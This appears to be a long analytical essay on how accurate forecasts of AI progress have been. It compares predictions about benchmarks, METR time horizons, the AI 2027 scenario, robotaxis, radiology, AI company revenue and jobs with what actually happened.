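METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It estimates a task's length as the time a human expert needs to do it. If a model has an 80% time horizon of three hours, METR expects it to succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours.

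The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

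The public's forecast thus proved too low within three weeks of the survey's start. For the experts' forecast to be right, the longest time horizon would have to grow by only about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months, after doubling in less than a month. Todd had forecast a time horizon of six hours by the end of the year, and in late October he thought this was on track.

The panel's longer forecasts look too cautious as well. The experts gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings. But it is too early to call these forecasts wrong, and longer horizons are hard to measure. Cotra notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 50% time horizon of 24 hours accurately, and new tasks could make later results less comparable with earlier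 ones.

### One solved problem, three probabilities

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Optimistic panelists often cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. Pessimists replied that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and many thought language models lacked the necessary creativity. According to Todd, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the remaining problems about a year after the survey.

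The gap between probability and outcome is 90 percentage points for 2027 and only 40 for 2040, so the undershoot seems to shrink at longer horizons. This is because a person's probability that something will happen by a later date must be at least as high as their probability for an earlier date. The same pattern will appear for any event that happens before the first deadline, while an event that never happens will produce the largest overshoot at the last deadline. Comparing the horizons properly would take many such questions.

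Some panelists also gave low probabilities for a reason unrelated to AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award the prize until at least two years after publication, so panelists who thought the question required an award considered 2027 almost impossible. Their forecasts may have been reasonable for the question as they understood it.

### A prediction about opinions, reported as a probability

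One of the panel's most quoted results had a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when surveyed at the end of 2030, not how probable the scenario was.

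The two numbers can be quite different. In one of titotal's examples, someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly seeing it if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. This is still a probability for the decision of the panel as a whole, while the real question was about the share of panelists.

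The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It worded the question that way so that it could score the answers even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to the experts' long-run expectations. The benchmark questions avoid this problem because panelists forecast the scores directly.

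### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its quantitative predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

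They call this figure a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving at half its speed. At a pace of 65%, progress takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted (a log ratio of −0.6), so six months of progress in the scenario would take about nine. This is an overshoot, but much smaller than the threefold delay at the upper end of Todd's rule for company leaders.

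The method of combining the predictions affected the overall figure more than five months of new data did. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want those seven to dominate, because their main uncertainty is how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. When they counted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

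Their choice seems reasonable, but a multiplier can be low for reasons other than slow progress. One of the lowest, at 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own software developers. One of the graders explained, in a reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, that this was mostly because they now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, not because they had changed their minds about how fast the speed-up was growing. A mistake about the starting point therefore appears in the total as slow progress.

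For METR's 80% time horizon, the direction of the error depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, so that forecast was slightly too slow. But the originally published graph contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve showed.

If the figures from February and July are comparable, most of the delay happened in 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered nearly six months of the scenario. At 75%, the fifteen months to July 2026 covered just over eleven. The six months to July 2026 therefore covered more than five months of the scenario, a pace of about 90%. Amara's law would predict an overshoot that shrinks as forecasts look further ahead, but for the law to hold, progress would later have to overtake the scenario. The boldest predictions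 are about 2027 and can't be checked yet.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the scenario's descriptions of events and found most on schedule. Personal assistants that could order a meal or book a trip appeared in 2025, and people made little use of them. Predictions like these are easier to get right than numerical forecasts, and the graders admit that some were already true when they published the scenario. The scenario clearly overestimated the top American company's lead over its American rivals, which was at most two months instead of three to nine.

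The overshoot is also weaker evidence about its writers' beliefs than it seems. Todd notes that *AI 2027* describes the course of events its writers considered most likely, and that this is faster than their median forecast. As explained earlier, such a scenario can be too early most of the time even if its writers are unbiased. They have nevertheless moved their forecasts later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI fully automating the writing of software was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

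### Did faulty tests limit the SWE-bench scores?

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey both forecast scores that were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. The survey's median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%.

A test can contain faulty problems that no model can pass, for example because the automatic checks reject a valid answer. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which would cap scores at around 90–95%. It doubts that such faults held scores down to about 80%, because models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once.

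Faulty problems cannot explain why the scenario was wrong about mid-2025, because the best score had risen six points above 74.5% by December. Progress was slower than the writers had expected. They may also have started from too high a figure. The scenario began at 72%, close to the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. AI Digest had refused to count that score because OpenAI had given the model five attempts at each problem. The best result that Binksmith and colleagues accepted by May 2025 was 70%. By mid-2025, models had made 19% of the predicted gain if measured from 72%, or 30% if measured from 70% to the same target.

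A limit on scores is a more plausible explanation for part of the survey's error. To reach the forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all the models Epoch AI examined had ever solved between them. Some respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly until they saturate, at about 90% by their estimate, and forecast a number close to that. They didn't account for how slowly a model might approach the limit.

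The limit also affects how large the error looks. On a scale that ends at 100%, the forecast of 88% was seven points too high, or 0.55 in log odds. If the scale ends at 90%, the forecast and the actual score must both be divided by 0.9 before they are converted, and the error grows to 1.6. The overshoot may therefore reflect a serious misjudgement of how hard the last solvable problems were. But Epoch AI thinks the result may also have been partly chance, and does not advise forecasters in general to change their views much because of it.

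### Todd's reasons for expecting too little

Todd has examined his own forecasts for the causes of these errors. In March 2025 he published rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now thinks about three were on track and three or four were too low.

His main explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether this would last. He often chose a forecast halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he thinks he also underestimated the chance that it would speed up further.

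Suppose that an ability had been doubling every seven months and now doubles every four. A forecaster who is unsure which rate will continue might predict a number of doublings halfway between the two. If the faster trend continues, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 1.6 after one year and 3.8 after three. If progress returns to the slower trend, the forecast will be too high at both dates. Choosing the midpoint is sensible when both outcomes are about equally likely, so one period in which the faster trend continued does not prove that Todd was biased.

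The other mistake Todd identifies is thinking about benchmark scores linearly. He had not fully appreciated that a two-point gain is a much bigger step from 2% than from 10%. This is a form of exponential-growth bias, and it matters most when scores are low.

The choice of scale explains little of the recent surprise on FrontierMath, where scores were already in the middle of the range. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, about eight and a half months later. Adding the same number of points over the next eight and a half months gives 62% for September 2026, and adding the same gain in log odds gives 67%. The actual score was 94%, so even a forecaster who used the right scale would have needed to expect faster progress or foresee that Epoch AI would correct so many of the problems.

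Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His forecast of METR's time horizon supports this. But his forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, made in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, was still much too low. He expected a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, and by his own account AI reached 53% before the end of 2025.

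## Forecasts of deployment, revenue and economic effects

The AI Digest respondents were close on several benchmarks for the end of 2025 but missed badly on two signs of AI's wider effects. AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what they expected, while public concern about AI was less than a third of their forecast. Other deployment forecasts also erred in both directions. Forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists were far too early, while most forecasts of AI companies' sales were too low.

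### Why use can lag behind ability

A model can set a benchmark record with one good run, but a product has to work nearly every time. If a self-driving car handles 99.9% of junctions correctly and an average trip includes 50 of them, the car will complete about 95% of its trips without a mistake. That is enough for an impressive demonstration, but a company giving 400,000 rides a week would have mistakes on about 20,000 of them. To bring that down to one ride in 10,000, the car would have to make 500 times fewer mistakes per junction.

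Rare problems can also affect every car at once. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power failure across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that left Waymo's driverless taxis facing dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 that day, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

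Regulation and a loss of public trust can stop a service that works most of the time. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. GM suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024.

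A driverless taxi also saves less money than it seems to, because drivers do other work besides driving. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and other people clean and charge the cars. It has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its vehicles. A better driving model would make fewer mistakes, but Waymo would still need people for tasks such as closing doors.

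### Self-driving forecasts for 2017 to 2021

The best-known forecasts about self-driving cars came from the companies developing them.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | Ford had no such service in 2021, and its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars give most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them |
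| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none |

Very few driverless cars were on the road at the time. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. At the end of 2021, nobody could yet buy a driverless ride in San Francisco.

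All five forecasts overshot, but by different amounts. If we ignore the words "at scale", GM's service took about 4.6 years instead of the roughly two GM had allowed, a log ratio of about −1.1. More than four times the period Musk predicted has already passed, and Tesla is still far short of a million robotaxis. Todd's rule that company leaders' promises take up to three times as long as stated would have covered GM's delay but not Musk's.

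In 2016 the research firm BI Intelligence forecast that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, counting any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited help from the driver. Carmakers may well have sold 10 million such cars by then, so the forecast was probably better than people suggest when they quote it as an absurd failure. As a forecast of cars without drivers, it was wrong by a factor of thousands.

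These examples are famous partly because they failed, so a list drawn up before the outcomes were known is better evidence. Since 2017, Brooks has kept a list of 20 self-driving forecasts by major executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and Brooks judges that none has come true, even late. Brooks grades strictly and does not count a car as driverless if it can call a remote worker for help. A more lenient grader might decide that some of the forecasts came true late, but it would be hard to argue that any of them were too cautious.

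### Robotaxi service in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now a real but small business. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week, and by late October it operated in 15 American cities. Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail one of its cars since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo's main American competitor, Amazon's Zoox, serves much smaller areas. In mid-2026 Tesla's robotaxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

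Waymo has 4,000 vehicles (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Musk forecast one million for 2020, 250 times as many.

The service also costs more to run than you would expect from the number of rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed data that Waymo must give the state regulator. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier. But over the third quarter its cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months after a series of safety incidents. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though both figures include other businesses.

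Hubbard's data also help show how driverless these taxis are. Brooks writes that people believe the cars need remote help every few miles. Waymo reported 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, or about one every 200 miles and four for every 100 rides. Waymo's figure may be compatible with that belief if staff also answer many requests from cars that don't need to stop.

In February, Waymo said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. With two months left in the year, it had opened in roughly half that many. It also plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would require its fleet to grow fivefold in about 14 months, after growing less than threefold in the previous 17.

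### Brooks's forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. He expected all three to move slowly, which many readers took for pessimism. After eight years, he judged that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

That verdict depends partly on predictions unrelated to AI. For example, he expected electric cars to reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He was also too optimistic about rockets.

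Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them hard to get wrong. If Brooks says that something will happen no earlier than 2028, the prediction is wrong only if it happens before then, and is still correct if it happens in 2060. Someone who made such predictions with near-term dates would have a nearly perfect record without knowing much about how long anything takes.

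Even so, Brooks made one large error in the other direction. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo was offering a very similar service in San Francisco by 2024. The wait from the start of 2018 was less than half Brooks's minimum, a log ratio of at least +1.

Brooks does not fully accept that this was a mistake, because remote workers help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops passengers away from their door. The first objection is reasonable, since companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. But he has since agreed, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, to count services with remote help as driverless taxis when judging another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have them before 2028. By that standard, the 2032 prediction was far too late.

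The 50-city prediction will almost certainly come true, but by a smaller margin than Brooks expected. In mid-2026 he thought Waymo would finish the year in ten cities and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo was already in 15 by late October, so if he and Waymo count cities the same way, it would have to grow a little more than threefold.

Brooks also gives himself credit for predicting that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which became widely recognized in 2023, as that next big thing. This seems generous, because language models are a form of deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work makes clear. His predictions about robots have held up better. He predicted that no robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out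 of bed, would be in use before 2028, and he has not seen a reliable demonstration of even one.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

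Hinton's prediction about AI's ability should be judged separately from his advice about training radiologists. AI had not overtaken radiologists in general by 2021, but it has become very useful for some kinds of image. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer had 44% fewer scans to read and found more cancers, though people still made the final decisions. Hinton's longer deadline passed in autumn 2026, and whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists depends on the scans and radiologists being compared.

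The advice was clearly wrong. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals also offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Training a radiologist takes most of a decade from the start of medical school, so hospitals that followed the advice in 2016 would have run short just as demand for scans reached new highs.

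Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. This is a milder claim than his original one because it no longer predicts fewer radiologists. The original forecast was wrong partly because it treated reading images as the whole job. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to patients and other doctors, and carry out procedures. If AI makes each scan cheaper or quicker to read, doctors may also order more of them.

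### Revenue forecasts

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low. They usually concern annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found this the survey's most striking result, given how optimistic the respondents were about AI.

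A few respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the year's total. The other 22 didn't say which they meant.

A more important cause was that the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey gave the latest figure as $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly half of the error on a ratio scale. The other half arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

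*AI 2027* was much more accurate for the first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and that it reached about $20 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as in the scenario. The scenario's next revenue figure was further off, with the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

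Chatbots and coding tools avoid many of the obstacles that delayed driverless taxis. Customers can start using them within minutes, usually without a regulator's permission, and can check their work before relying on it. This probably explains why sales of language models could grow so much faster than use of self-driving cars, but not why forecasters failed to expect it.

### The $20 billion correction

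Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd writes that they had reached $100 billion by July. The two companies count sales differently, so the underestimate is hard to measure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their models through partners, such as cloud computing companies. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner passes $50 on to the AI company, the AI company can report revenue of $100 (gross) or $50 (net). In September 2026 news organisations widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) then reported that someone had adjusted this figure upwards to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. On OpenAI's usual method it was about $50 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate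 is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) gives about the same figure for the end of November.

The lower figure also fits better with OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, an average rate of $40 billion a year. If OpenAI was at or slightly below that rate in July, Anthropic would have needed a rate of at least $60 billion for the two to reach $100 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's rate two months later at about $65 billion, so a combined $100 billion in July is possible, but that date may be slightly early.

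By late September the forecast looks too low under any of the methods.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Compared with the $90 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $65 billion | $135 billion | 50% higher |
| Each company's own method | $50 billion | $65 billion | $115 billion | 28% higher |
| Partners' share removed for both | $50 billion | about $46 billion | about $96 billion | 7% higher |

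The last row is based on the assumption that partners keep the same share of Anthropic's gross revenue as of OpenAI's, which may be wrong. If they keep more than 38% of Anthropic's, the total falls below $90 billion. So the superforecasters probably underestimated revenue, but the error could be anywhere from trivial to large, and the forecast's deadline is a few weeks away.

The choice of method also affects the comparison for *AI 2027*. Its forecast of $38 billion for September 2026 was 42% below Anthropic's $65 billion, but only 24% below OpenAI's $50 billion.

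Some revenue forecasts have been too cautious, but Todd thinks his may prove too high. His median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, about twice the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic had in September, as calculated by the companies' own methods. He still expects the actual figure to fall within his range.

### Use at work and public concern

Forecasters also expected too little use of AI at work. Todd reports that most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought people would use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7%. The share had been about 4.1% in November 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the panel's forecast implied no growth over the next year. Use actually grew by nearly 40%.

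Recent estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten, according to Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) in *Firm Data on AI*. Their survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Anyone who forecasts "AI adoption" without naming a measure could later choose one that makes the forecast look too high or too low.

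Public concern is the clearest recent case of forecasts being too high. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share had been about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Some respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to reach the public within the year.

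In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.625% is only about six respondents. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The question also doesn't count people who worry a great deal about AI but name inflation first. But the forecast was more than three times the actual share, while actual revenue was nearly twice what the same people forecast for the same date. Neither the forecast horizon nor their general optimism about AI can explain why the two errors went in opposite directions.

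### Jobs and output

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or total output by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. This is consistent with the surge in revenue, because even $115 billion is less than half a percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

Executives report the same gap between use and effect in their own firms. When Yotzov and colleagues surveyed them between November 2025 and January 2026, more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected productivity to rise more, by 2.25%. Employees in the United States expected AI to increase employment at their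 firms by 0.5%.

The survey does not record what these executives expected in 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of them probably expected no effects from AI. Its results therefore do not show that an earlier forecast failed, or that the current one will fail in the same way. Only a second survey around the end of 2028 can show whether the expected effects keep moving further into the future. Even then, executives will have to estimate what would have happened at their firms without AI.

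The boldest forecast about jobs is also too recent to score. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment did not reach that range in the first year, but the forecast period runs until May 2030. The expert panel's median forecast was that US white-collar jobs would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend.

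### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous long-range estimate about AI and jobs has no firm date. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of each occupation, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as high-risk.

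Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do "perhaps over the next decade or two", which puts the deadline somewhere between 2023 and 2033. They said they were not predicting how many jobs employers would actually automate, so their estimate is closer to a capability forecast. Many people took it to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. Read that way, it would be far too high, because the number of Americans in paid jobs outside farming has grown from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 155 million.

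Frey and Osborne's estimates seem to have been wrong in both directions as a forecast of capability. They gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of being automatable, which looks reasonable in cities where Waymo operates. They gave cashiers 97%, but shops still employ millions of them. They gave software developers who write applications about 4%, writers 4% and mathematicians 5%, because they thought creative work would be one of the last obstacles to automation. AI now does much of the work in all three occupations, and it has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

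Estimates also depend on the method. Other economists soon objected that even a "high-risk" occupation includes some tasks that are much harder to automate than others. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used the tasks individual workers reported and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. The two estimates can't both have been right about what machines would be able to do, but nobody can say how wrong either was, because there was no fixed date and no agreed test for "automatable".

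### Near and far forecasts of the same thing

Self-driving cars are the most promising place to look for Amara's pattern of overestimating the short run and underestimating the long run, but different people made the two errors. Executives expected too much by 2021. Brooks, who was not inclined to overestimate the short run, predicted that a full taxi service would not arrive before 2032, which proved much too late.

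In a 2016 essay, Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would give most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. Both forecasts, at horizons of five and nine years, were far too early. Longer-range forecasts have done no better. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed visitors a model of 1960 with automated motorways. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that fleets of self-driving electric cars could provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year.

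Revenue forecasts also haven't shifted from too high to too low, because the early ones were mostly too low already. Actual revenue exceeded the *AI 2027* forecast by about 10% at eight months and by between 30% and 70% at 17 months, depending on the company used for comparison. Nobody has yet scored a ten-year revenue forecast for these companies.

In 2018 a simulation by the consulting firm McKinsey projected that about 70% of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030, and that world output would be about 16% higher as a result. If the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found is comparable, adoption is about four years ahead of the forecast, at least in rich countries. The effect on output is still far below 16%, though McKinsey expected most of it to come late in the period. By 2030 the forecast could prove too low on adoption and too high on output.

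The expert panel's 2030 forecasts will be a better test because panelists gave numbers for well-defined series. The table shows how fast each series would have to grow from its latest level to match the forecast.

| Measure in the United States | Recent level | Forecasts for 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Experts 18%, public 10% | 26% and 12% |
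| Driverless share of rideshare trips | About 0.7% in February 2026 | Experts 20%, public 12%, superforecasters 8% | About 100%, 80% and 65% |

The 0.7% is an estimate that assumes the total number of rideshare trips has not changed since late 2024, when Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week and the share was 0.27%. If use at work keeps growing by nearly 40% a year, it will reach about 30% by the end of 2030, far above either forecast. If it instead grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 14%, between the two forecasts.

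Driverless rides roughly doubled each year between late 2024 and early 2026, about the pace required for the experts' forecast to come true. If they grow by 50% a year, as they recently did in California, they will make up only about 5% of trips by the end of 2030, and all three groups' forecasts will have been too high. Waymo would be well ahead of that pace if it meets its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.
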